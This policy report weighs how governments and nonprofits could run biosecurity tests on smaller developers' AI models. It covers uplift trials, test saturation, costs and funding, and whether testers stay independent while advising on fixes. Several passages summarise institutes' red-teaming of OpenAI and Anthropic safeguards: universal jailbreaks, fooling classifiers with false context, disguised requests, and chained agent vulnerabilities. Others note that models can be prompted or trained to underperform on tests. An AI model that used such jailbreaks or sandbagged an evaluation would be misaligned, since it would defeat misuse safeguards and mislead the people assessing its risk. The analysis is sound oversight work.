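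Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks represented the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the study used a harmless one. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

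Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge success by three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. All three were completed by 5.2% of the AI group (4 people) and 6.6% of the internet group (5 people), a difference far too small to be meaningful. In the transcripts, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

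The trial could not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Combining all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have been a slight handicap or a substantial benefit.

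The models in the trial had done well on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, yet the study did not detect that they helped novices finish the core sequence. In screening, a high score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, but it would be wrong to withhold a small developer's model on that score alone.

The computer-based study found a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI.

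With AI models, people's adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, so it makes the effect sound slightly bigger than it was. On the virology test, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with novices is not entirely fair. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, probably because every participant had already received the key scientific paper.

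Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without human users, and on most tasks the best model beat the novices who were using AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. This supports screening by question sets, since a model that cannot answer the questions by itself is unlikely to help a novice answer them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test on which people with AI beat every model. But a few participants had found questions from that test on the internet, which may explain some of the assisted group's advantage.

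The studies suggest that a question set is better at clearing weak models than at identifying dangerous ones. A model probably needs to know the answers to be of much help, but that knowledge does not seem to be enough to get a novice through the laboratory work. This inference rests on two studies of the same generation of models, and it may not hold for a biological design tool that does not answer questions.

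A low score can be false even if the model didn't refuse any questions. The AI Security Institute has found that models can deliberately underperform on a test when a prompt tells them to, though by December 2025 it had no evidence of any doing so unprompted. Large companies with reputations to protect have little reason to make their models underperform, but a service open to developers it doesn't know would have to consider that an applicant might train a model to fail.

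The laboratory trial takes too much work to use as a routine test. Its participants put in about 22,600 hours, or roughly 566 working weeks, which is more than the twelve hypothetical evaluators work in a year. It would be more practical to run such a trial every year or two with the best models available and use the results to decide what score on a question set should cause concern.

### When a test stops working

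A test is saturated when it no longer distinguishes usefully between high-scoring models. A saturated screening test can flag too many models or too few, depending on where the tester has set the cut-off.

Flagging every model that beats human experts was a sensible rule when few models could. Now that even downloadable models easily beat experts on virology questions, the rule would flag a large share of serious general-purpose models. If false alarms in the invented example rose from 6% to 50%, the service would have to do 78 full evaluations and would need about 2,000 person-weeks.

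Testers could respond by raising the cut-off, which works while the best models still get many questions wrong. On AISI's private biology set, the best models' lead over the experts at the end of 2025 implies a score of about 61%, which leaves some room for higher scores. Once the best models all score above 90%, though, the gaps between them become smaller than the margin of error, so which models get flagged depends partly on luck. Some of the remaining errors may also come from faulty questions.

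Leaked questions cause a different problem, because an inflated score can lead testers to run a full evaluation on a model that may not need one. The remedy for both problems is a steady supply of new, harder questions. If recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, as Ellison and colleagues found, a short test of hard questions could be more useful than a long test of easy ones.

The tester also has to find out how many dangerous models the screening test misses. It could run the test on models that AISI or the US centre has already fully evaluated, and see whether it flags the right ones. This would take much less work than fully evaluating a random sample of the models the test has cleared. In the invented example, the 134 cleared models include about one that is dangerous. Fully evaluating five of them would take 120 person-weeks and have about a 3% chance of finding it.

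### Ways to add capacity

Shared software is the easiest way to save effort. AISI's Inspect has been free since May 2024, and Singapore has a similar tool called Moonshot. Both come with many public tests. Zhang and colleagues used Inspect to give models multiple-choice questions and mark the answers, so it already works for biology. With a common tool, a tester in one country can repeat another's work without rewriting the code, and a startup can do a trial run before it applies.

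This saves engineers' time but not biologists', and a service would still need its own private questions, some of which outside companies could write. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to get a test built: government can build it, work with a contractor, give grants to third parties, or leave it to the AI companies. It also recommends that someone broker relationships between evaluators and AI companies, which would especially help startups that don't know any evaluators.

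Scale AI, which builds tests for companies and governments, tested about 30 leading models on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. It released DualChem in October 2026 under a research agreement with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when models identified a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it.

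DualChem therefore has plenty of room before it saturates, and Scale has kept the data private. But it covers chemistry, which the government chose, and doesn't measure a model's knowledge of viruses. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and the first test appeared about 20 months later. A second should be quicker because the agreement is already in place. If it took as long, the questions might be too easy for models by the time anyone could use them.

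Dividing the work between institutes could ease the shortage of biologists. INESIA could screen French startups' models, the Singapore institute could screen those from South-East Asia, and both could send the few that raised concerns to AISI. The institutes would first need to trust each other's screening, and the network's guidance on comparable methods is a start. They would also have to decide which of them holds the test questions. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should share as much as possible but withhold sensitive material such as biological and chemical datasets. By that reasoning, one institute should run the most sensitive questions for everyone instead of sending copies to nine others.

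Politics can disrupt such an arrangement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked the two companies in September 2026 not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them, and a senior US official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving access to anyone outside the United States. By October, AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology could not assume that such access was permanent.

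Smaller developers' models may be easier to share out among testers than frontier ones. Most would fall outside a policy that covers only frontier models, and fewer of them raise the commercial and national security concerns that made the US government cautious. Open-weight models are the easiest to share out, because a developer that is about to publish its weights risks little by giving them to a foreign institute a few weeks early.

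## What an open service would cost the public

Britain and the United States are the governments best placed to run an open testing service. Britain gives AISI several times what the United States gives its centre, and in October 2026 it promised much more. Neither government appears to have published what it costs to test one model, so any cost estimate for a service open to smaller developers has to rely on staff time and guesses about overheads.

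### The US centre's budget

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the lawmakers' statement on the spending bill, which set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and allowed up to $10 million of it for the centre.

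The centre also has a two-year loan of $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. The fund's managers have prioritized full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026), so the loan may help the centre now but reduce its budget later.

Two press comparisons with Britain differ because only one counts part of the loan. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November put the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer added half of the loan, making $15 million, and gave a ratio of almost six to one. The first comparison implies an AISI budget of about $80 million a year and the second almost $90 million, so they roughly agree about AISI. That is £60 million to £67 million at the exchange rate used by Reid (2026)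 in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg report that mistakenly prints euros instead of pounds.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, double its regular funding. It would also require the centre to set up a process for voluntary evaluation agreements, which could cover biological threats. Applicants would have to show that they can develop or evaluate a "covered" AI system, a term the centre would have 180 days to define. A broad definition would give small American developers their first written route to a federal biological test, though the centre could still turn them down.

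Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, thinks $20 million is too little. In committee on 25 June 2026 he proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributed the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. At a hearing in July Obernolte again said the need was "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre could use more money, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. The draft Great American AI Act has a similar figure, $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. None of these accounts breaks the $100 million down into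 staff, tests or facilities, so it looks like an informed guess.

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. The bill tracker Modern Action still listed that as the latest action on 5 August, and there is no sign of a full House vote since. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, somebody will have to introduce it again.

Even if a bill passed, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and a stopgap law runs until 11 December. On 20 November negotiators were no nearer to a deal, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. For planning purposes, the centre has $10 million a year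 and what is left of a loan.

### AISI's increase and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's Budget of 28 October 2026 included the additional £120 million for AISI, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Press accounts do not give the number of years the money covers. It would nearly triple the institute's budget if spent in one year, or add £30 million a year, an increase of about half, if spread over four. The government has not announced that any of it is for smaller developers.

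The same package created the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent nonprofit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its initial tasks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), are detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. These tasks do not include testing developers' models, but the lab's wider mission, to help the UK "understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats", leaves room for a later decision to add an open service.

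The headline total of £300 million also overstates what the lab could spend on testers. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are offering credits and access to their models rather than cash. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing and model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab could use credits to run an AI judge that marks answers, or to run the companies' own models as a comparison, but not to pay a virologist's salary or build a secure server room. If the companies value the credits at the price customers pay, their contributions probably cost them less than £200 million.

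A startup might also hesitate to send unreleased weights to a lab that depends on the startup's largest competitors for computing. AISI has already accepted company money for its Alignment Project, which supports research on keeping AI systems under human control. OpenAI and Microsoft pledged funds to the project, according to Capacity's *UK launches £40m moonshot AI lab to challenge the US and China*. However, funding general research is less sensitive than funding an organisation that handles rivals' models.

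The lab's public money comes from the £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Reid reports that the other £65 million is for countermeasures against pathogens. Britain has therefore decided to spend heavily on AI and biology, but it has put the new biosecurity money into defending against outbreaks and left model testing to AISI.

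### The cost of one more model

Some of a tester's costs barely depend on how many models it tests. It has to write secret questions, pay specialists to check them, and build facilities secure enough for unreleased weights. Other costs, mainly staff time, arise with each model. The average cost per model screened is

$$\frac{F}{n} + s + r\,e$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost for the year, $n$ is the number of models screened, $s$ is the cost of a screening test, $r$ is the share of models that go on to a full evaluation, and $e$ is the cost of that evaluation.

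The invented service with twelve evaluators can supply the staff time. Suppose that a person-week costs £5,000, including pensions, management and office space. That comes to £220,000 a year for each evaluator, which is plausible beside AISI's ordinary pay limit of £145,000. At that rate a screening test costs £5,000 and a full evaluation, at 24 person-weeks, costs £120,000. Screening 150 models and fully evaluating 15 then costs

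$$150 \times £5{,}000 + 15 \times £120{,}000 = £2.55\text{ million}$$

If fixed costs are £5 million a year (also an invented figure), the total is £7.55 million, or about £50,000 per model screened. This average depends heavily on how many developers apply. The next table assumes that one model in ten always needs a full evaluation and that the service can hire enough people.

| Models screened in a year | Fixed cost per model | Testing cost per model | Average cost per model |
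|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | £166,700 | £17,000 | £183,700 |
| 150 | £33,300 | £17,000 | £50,300 |
| 300 | £16,700 | £17,000 | £33,700 |

Testing one more model adds about £17,000, a third of the average cost per model when 150 are tested. The rest of that average is fixed costs, which favours expanding an existing tester over founding a new one. AISI already has secure facilities and a private set of biology questions, so its extra cost for 150 models might be much closer to £2.55 million, or about 4% of its budget before the October increase. It would still have some fixed costs, because it would have to keep replacing used questions.

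The same service would be a much bigger commitment for the United States. It would cost £7.55 million, or about $10 million, which is as much as the centre's entire appropriation for 2026. H.R. 9363 would add another $10 million a year, but the service would use all of it. The bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal pay rules, and the service's twelve evaluators would fill most of those places if hired that way.

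A poor screening test would add more to the cost of the service than the buildings would. If the test became saturated and 78 models went on to full evaluation instead of 15, staff costs would rise from £2.55 million to about £10.1 million, and the average cost per model would double to about £100,000. Spending more on good screening questions could therefore save money overall.

The example leaves out several costs. The rough figures below rest on further assumptions:

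- Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues worked about 22,600 hours. At £15 an hour, their pay alone would come to about £340,000, before any laboratory, materials or supervisors.
- A long run in AISI's hacking tests cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If each full evaluation used 500 runs at that price, computing for 15 models would cost about £260,000.
- If every one of the 15 developers needed a retest that took a quarter as long as the full evaluation, the retests would cost £450,000.

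Together these add about £1 million, or 14%. Computing is the least certain item, because a large model may be expensive to host and an agent may do better with a larger computing budget. The public budget also omits the developer's own costs. Even if the test is free, giving up two engineers for a month is a substantial cost for a startup.

### Taxpayers and donors

If taxpayers fund the whole service, more developers will apply. Some won't need a biological test, so the service would have to screen applicants strictly. A government would also be paying to protect people in other countries, and might face pressure to admit only domestic firms. But an attacker can download a foreign startup's weights just as easily as a domestic one's, so excluding foreign firms would save money but undermine the service's purpose.

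Public funding can also fail because of politics unrelated to the service. The US centre's appropriation stayed flat for three years while models improved rapidly. In November, Steptoe called a December government shutdown a growing possibility. A shutdown that sent the testers home could leave a startup six weeks from release without test results, and it might release its model anyway.

Philanthropic funding avoids the annual fight over government budgets and already supports part of this work. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant of $37,000 for measuring how groups of experts perform on the Virology Capabilities Test. The US grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also gave SecureBio $18,550 towards an online dashboard of AI models' biology scores. These small grants paid for useful additions to existing tests. Running SecureBio costs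 far more, and the grantmaker gave it $4 million over three years in general support.

That support is about $1.3 million (£1 million) a year, and SecureBio can use it for work other than AI. The hypothetical service would need more than seven times as much. A few wealthy donors could afford it, but they could change their priorities when a grant ended. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic money for AI assessors unpredictable and insufficient. Donors would also decide, in effect, which country's developers or which kinds of model got help, without being accountable to voters.

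SecureBio recovers some of its costs by licensing tests to large developers. It does not appear to publish its prices, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its AI work the licences cover. A nonprofit could still extend this approach by charging large companies enough for its question sets to fund new ones, then using the new questions to screen small firms' models for little more than the cost of staff time. The arrangement would fail if the large companies built their own tests and stopped buying.

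### Fees and a pooled fund

A service could charge each developer according to its means. Suppose 100 of the 150 applicants pay nothing, 40 pay £5,000 each and 10 pay £50,000 each. The fees would raise £700,000, about 9% of the total cost. Sliding fees can discourage frivolous applications and recover some of the cost from richer firms, but somebody else would still have to fund most of the service.

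Raising fees to cover the full cost could make the service more expensive per applicant. If a £50,000 charge drove away half the applicants, the fixed costs would fall on the other 75, and the average cost per applicant would rise to about £84,000. Raising the charge to that level would drive away more. The developers who left might not be those with the safest models, because a firm that suspects a bad result has the least reason to pay for a test.

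If the service billed developers for a full evaluation only when the screening test flagged their model, a false alarm would cost a developer £120,000, and more than half of the flagged models in the invented queue are false alarms. Developers would learn to withdraw after the screening test. A single fee on entry avoids this. The fee should depend on the money a firm has raised as well as its revenue, because a startup with £100 million from investors may have no sales.

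A pooled fund would put the cost on large AI companies. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at about $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it. The estimate appears to use the companies' total capital spending, so it may be too high if some of that spending is unrelated to AI.

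Even so, one contribution at the bottom of the range would fund the hypothetical service for a year. Testing would be free to small developers, so demand should be about the same as with public funding. The large companies would also benefit, because an attack involving a startup's model could bring strict new rules for the whole industry.

They would also be paying to test their competitors, and might want a say in who gets tested and how thoroughly. Koivula and Tlaie propose independent management partly to address concerns about competition law, which could arise when rivals share costs. Any company could also leave a voluntary fund after a bad report or a poor year, and those that remained would have to pay more. A compulsory levy would fix this, but only a legislature could impose one.

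Public money seems best suited to the fixed costs, such as secret questions and secure facilities. These are also useful for AISI's other work, and a tester cannot build them if its income varies with the number of applicants. Fees or a pooled fund could cover the roughly £17,000 cost of each additional model, and could grow with demand. Philanthropy would be most useful for a trial period, before a government has enough evidence to commit.

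### Whether the public should subsidise private products

Taxpayers would pay to test products from which investors hope to profit. Startups normally pay for their own lawyers and security checks, and it is reasonable to ask why biological tests should be different. A startup may also benefit commercially from telling customers that a government laboratory found no concern.

Governments already pay to test some private products when the danger extends beyond the buyer. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The comparison is imperfect because an AI tester has to keep the most sensitive biological results confidential. The public would therefore see less of what it paid for than it does with crash scores, which drivers can use to choose a car.

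Britain already subsidises AI firms. The same Budget gave another £140 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs promising British AI companies, according to Professional Security. The hypothetical service would cost about a twentieth of that. A government that invests in AI startups could reasonably make a biosecurity test a condition of the investment, at least for startups whose models might need one.

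The stronger argument for a subsidy is that most of the benefit goes to people other than the developers. Suppose that a deliberate outbreak would cost a country £100 billion, which is also an invented figure. A service costing £7.55 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of such an outbreak by about 1 in 13,000. But nobody could measure so small a change, and the same arithmetic would justify almost any project aimed at a large enough disaster. It would be fairer to compare the service with other ways to spend the money, such as better screening of DNA orders, which could stop an attacker regardless of which AI model they had used.

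The cost per dangerous model found is a more practical measure. In the invented queue, the service finds about seven dangerous models a year, for roughly £1.1 million each. If only one of the 150 models were dangerous, finding it would cost more than £7 million. Spending £1.1 million to keep a dangerous open-weight model from being published looks modest, provided the developer acts on the result, but spending over £7 million is harder to defend when the money could go elsewhere.

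Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but a government could find out cheaply before committing to an open service. AISI or the US centre could screen 50 open-weight models that small developers have already published, then fully evaluate the five that cause most concern. Developers would not need to apply, and the staff time would cost £850,000 at the rates assumed here.

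## Whether a tester can advise on fixes and stay independent

A developer that takes a bad test result seriously has to change something, such as its training data, its filters or its release plan. Large companies have specialists who can work out what to change, but a startup without a biologist will probably ask the tester, which may later have to judge whether its own advice worked. Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for the risk that an assessor judges leniently something it helped to design. AISI and SecureBio already have some experience with this dual role, since they both test large developers' safeguards and help improve them.

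### From reporting a flaw to vouching for the repair

Suppose a startup's filter blocks dangerous biology questions in English but misses many of them in other languages. The tester could help in several ways, and each affects a later retest differently.

| What the tester does | In this example | What it judges in a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the flaw | Tells the startup that questions in some languages get through | The startup's repair |
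| Explains the cause | Points out that the filter learned only from English examples | The repair and its own diagnosis |
| Recommends a remedy | Suggests retraining the filter on twenty languages | Its own recommendation |
| Helps to build the remedy | Writes or selects the new training examples | Its own work |
| Vouches for the result | Says publicly that the filter now works | Whatever it contributed earlier |

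The threat to independence begins mildly, when the tester explains the cause of a failure. If it blames the English-only training data, it will naturally retest the filter in other languages and may overlook a different weakness. Once it recommends a fix, a failed retest would also show that its advice was poor, so it has a reason to hope for a pass. That reason is strongest if it helped build the fix. Vouching for a fix doesn't create a conflict by itself, but it is much less credible when the tester designed the fix.

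Even an honest tester can miss flaws when it retests fixes it advised on. If its staff didn't think of an attack while giving advice, they probably won't think of it during the retest either.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outsiders can confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, or supplement its staff with expertise it lacks. A startup without biosecurity staff mostly needs the expertise, while its customers and the public want the tests confirmed and different methods tried. The Forum also expects a good assessor to have independent judgement and to give "actionable recommendations". Giving recommendations can conflict with independence when the assessor later checks a fix based on its own advice.

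Smaller developers have good reasons to want advice on fixes as well as a list of flaws. A startup that learns its model answered a dangerous question has to decide whether the answer was correct, whether it would help an attacker, and what to remove from the training data. If it removes too much, the model becomes less useful to legitimate scientists. General guidance may not help much, since *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few existing resources for evaluating AI give guidance that people can act on. The startup could hire a consultant, but testers recruit from the same small group of qualified people.

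### The 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented cases involve two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September 2025, each described how AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI, had helped strengthen its safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking the company's biological safeguards in May 2025. It tested the safeguards for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

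AISI looked for universal jailbreaks and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product configurations that let harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some filters. AISI then attacked the new version, and the cycle continued until GPT-5 came out in August. The two teams met about once a week, and their technical staff discussed how to address particular problems. AISI therefore reported flaws, helped explain them and may have recommended fixes, but OpenAI made the changes.

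AISI also did the retesting. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding. This comes close to an endorsement from the institute that had spent months helping to improve the system, and it appeared on the website of the company being tested. OpenAI did not give success rates or hours of effort from before and after the repairs, so readers cannot verify the improvement.

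CAISI's part in the OpenAI work concerned computer security. It found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed impossible to exploit. CAISI's team combined them with an attack on the agent itself, and about half the time this let the team take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Both institutes tested Anthropic's biological safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they repeatedly attacked its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to jailbreak Claude. The testers found ways to mislead the filters with false context and to disguise harmful requests. Anthropic fixed several of these individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards.

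The institutes also gave Anthropic broader advice on how much evidence its safety claims needed, how it should monitor a released model, and how quickly it could respond to a problem. This goes further than reporting flaws, because a tester who has told a company how much evidence is enough may find it awkward to call that evidence inadequate later. Anthropic kept giving the institutes newer versions to attack, so they retested safeguards that their own findings had shaped. Anthropic published the types of flaw and a general account of the repairs, but no retest scores.

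Both institutes referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The AI Security Institute said its work was meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems. NIST credited CAISI's research and evaluations with concrete security improvements. By contrast, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* shows that when the two institutes tested o1 in December 2024, they published an overview of their findings and a technical report under their own names. Outsiders learned more about the testers' own conclusions this way.

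Some evidence suggests that helping these companies did not make AISI lenient. By that December, it had still broken into every system it had tested. Transformer noted in 2026 that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. A tester protecting its own advice would have had little reason to keep finding faults. However, AISI may still have missed flaws that a tester with no part in the earlier work would have caught.

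### SecureBio's two roles

SecureBio has gone further than the institutes in helping to build safeguards. In 2025 it supplied several leading developers with training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their data, according to Mueller and Donoughe. These went directly into the design of several frontier models. It also worked on defences against jailbreaks. In the same year, SecureBio licensed tests to developers and assessed models before release.

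Mueller and Donoughe do not name the models that used the lists, so outsiders cannot tell whether SecureBio later tested any of them. They also do not say which flaws the lists corrected or who checked the results. If SecureBio tested a model after supplying its list, a topic missing from the list would probably be missing from the test too, because SecureBio would have decided what was dangerous in both cases. The model might also do better on SecureBio's tests than on tests from an organisation with different views about what is dangerous.

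SecureBio's rules for its own assessments build on AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. SecureBio helped write the standard, as did METR staff, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1 as requiring enough technical access, computing power and time for a thorough assessment. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally they should see its internals. They must also control the scope, methods and presentation of results.

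SecureBio has published how it applies the standard, along with some practices of its own:

- **Funding.** It sometimes asks a company to cover the cost of an assessment, but never accepts money that depends on the result. Its public reports disclose any funding.
- **Access.** It asks for a version close to the one the public will use and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its report.
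- **Analytic control.** SecureBio chooses the methods and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report beforehand and can identify confidential business information.
- **Redaction.** It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. A developer cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions.
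- **Held-back questions.** It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on tasks it has shared. Developers receive summary scores, so they cannot train towards particular tasks.

METR is stricter about money and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell use of their models.

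SecureBio's principles do not bar it from advising a developer on safeguards and then testing them, but they do require it to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which it covers in a separate policy. Adan and colleagues and SecureBio both describe AEF-1 without mentioning a ban on advising. The rules they describe mainly protect evaluators from pressure by developers, whereas a self-review threat comes from the evaluator's own interest in its advice being right. A disclosure such as "we supplied part of this model's filter list" would at least let readers take that interest into account.

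The rule on summary scores leaves a small firm without the detail it needs to fix its model. SecureBio could give the firm a starting point without revealing the questions by describing the type of weakness, for example that the model refuses direct requests but answers when a user claims to be a student.

A company can also influence an evaluator without paying it. Adan and colleagues define independence as freedom from undue influence by the developer or whoever supplies the computing, data and access. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that groups that designed tests without controlling the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and the study did not focus on biosecurity, but the finding is relevant to any tester that relies on company credits, as the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will.

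### Rules for auditors and certifiers

Other professions limit which services an assessor may combine. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from auditing a listed company while selling it certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial information systems. The firm can provide some services, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves. It can also tell the client about weaknesses in the client's financial controls, but the client must fix them.

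The international standard for organisations that certify products, ISO/IEC 17065, generally bars certifiers from consulting on the products they certify, though they may explain their findings. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, allows more variation. Under its 2012 edition, the most independent type of inspector takes no part in designing or making what it inspects. Another type may belong to an organisation that also designs or makes those items, provided the organisation keeps that work separate from inspection.

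In the filter example, rules like these would let a tester report the flaw and explain its cause, but would stop the tester from writing the new training examples and then certifying the filter. It is less clear whether the tester could recommend a remedy, because explaining that "your filter has seen only English" practically tells the startup what to do. A sensible limit for AI testers would be to describe what a good repair has to achieve and leave its design to the developer.

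Copying the strictest independence rules unchanged would be a mistake. A large company that cannot buy advice from its auditor can hire another accounting firm, but a startup may know of only one organisation with the right biological expertise. Banning that organisation from giving advice could leave the startup with an accurate report and no guidance on how to fix the problems it describes.

Brundage and colleagues suggest more flexible protections for AI auditors. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from an AI company. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but could not influence its conclusions, and the report would include recommendations. For licensed verification organisations, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses separating who pays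 for an evaluation from who carries it out. This would not remove the self-review threat, because an evaluator paid by a neutral fund can still become attached to its own advice.

### What collaboration adds

If a tester reports only whether a model passed, the developer has to find the cause of a failure on its own. In the OpenAI and Anthropic work, engineers could ask the testers what had happened and give them a repaired version soon afterwards. Such exchanges matter most before release, when a flaw has not yet reached the public.

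AISI also learned enough about OpenAI's safeguards to design attacks around them, and OpenAI built special configurations so that AISI could test parts of the system separately. Anthropic said sustained work uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did. Both companies benefit from describing the collaboration favourably, but Anthropic's claim is plausible because a complicated system takes time to understand.

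In a similar case outside biology, an employee of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that close access of this kind lets evaluators investigate unexpected findings, and that they should keep checking whether repairs still work as the company changes its systems.

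Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's release in September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still uncover problems, but the company loses the chance to use those findings to change its safeguards before launch.

Close access has a drawback as a way to measure risk. OpenAI acknowledged that AISI found some failures that an attacker without AISI's privileges would have struggled to discover. Finding them lets the company fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but to judge publicly how safe the product is, the tester also needs to attack it as an ordinary user would.

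A tester may also soften its findings to keep its access to a powerful company. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on this pressure, which can affect a report even when nobody censors it. The pressure is weaker with small developers, because a startup needs AISI far more than the reverse. A service for smaller developers could therefore face less of this pressure than existing arrangements do, but a greater risk of self-review, because its clients need more advice.

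A tester could stay more independent by publishing general guidance on fixes instead of advising each developer privately. If twenty startups build on the same open-weight model, many of them will probably have similar weaknesses, so one guide could cover the common fixes, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. The tester would still have some interest in its guide working, but other experts could criticise the guide before anyone relied on it.

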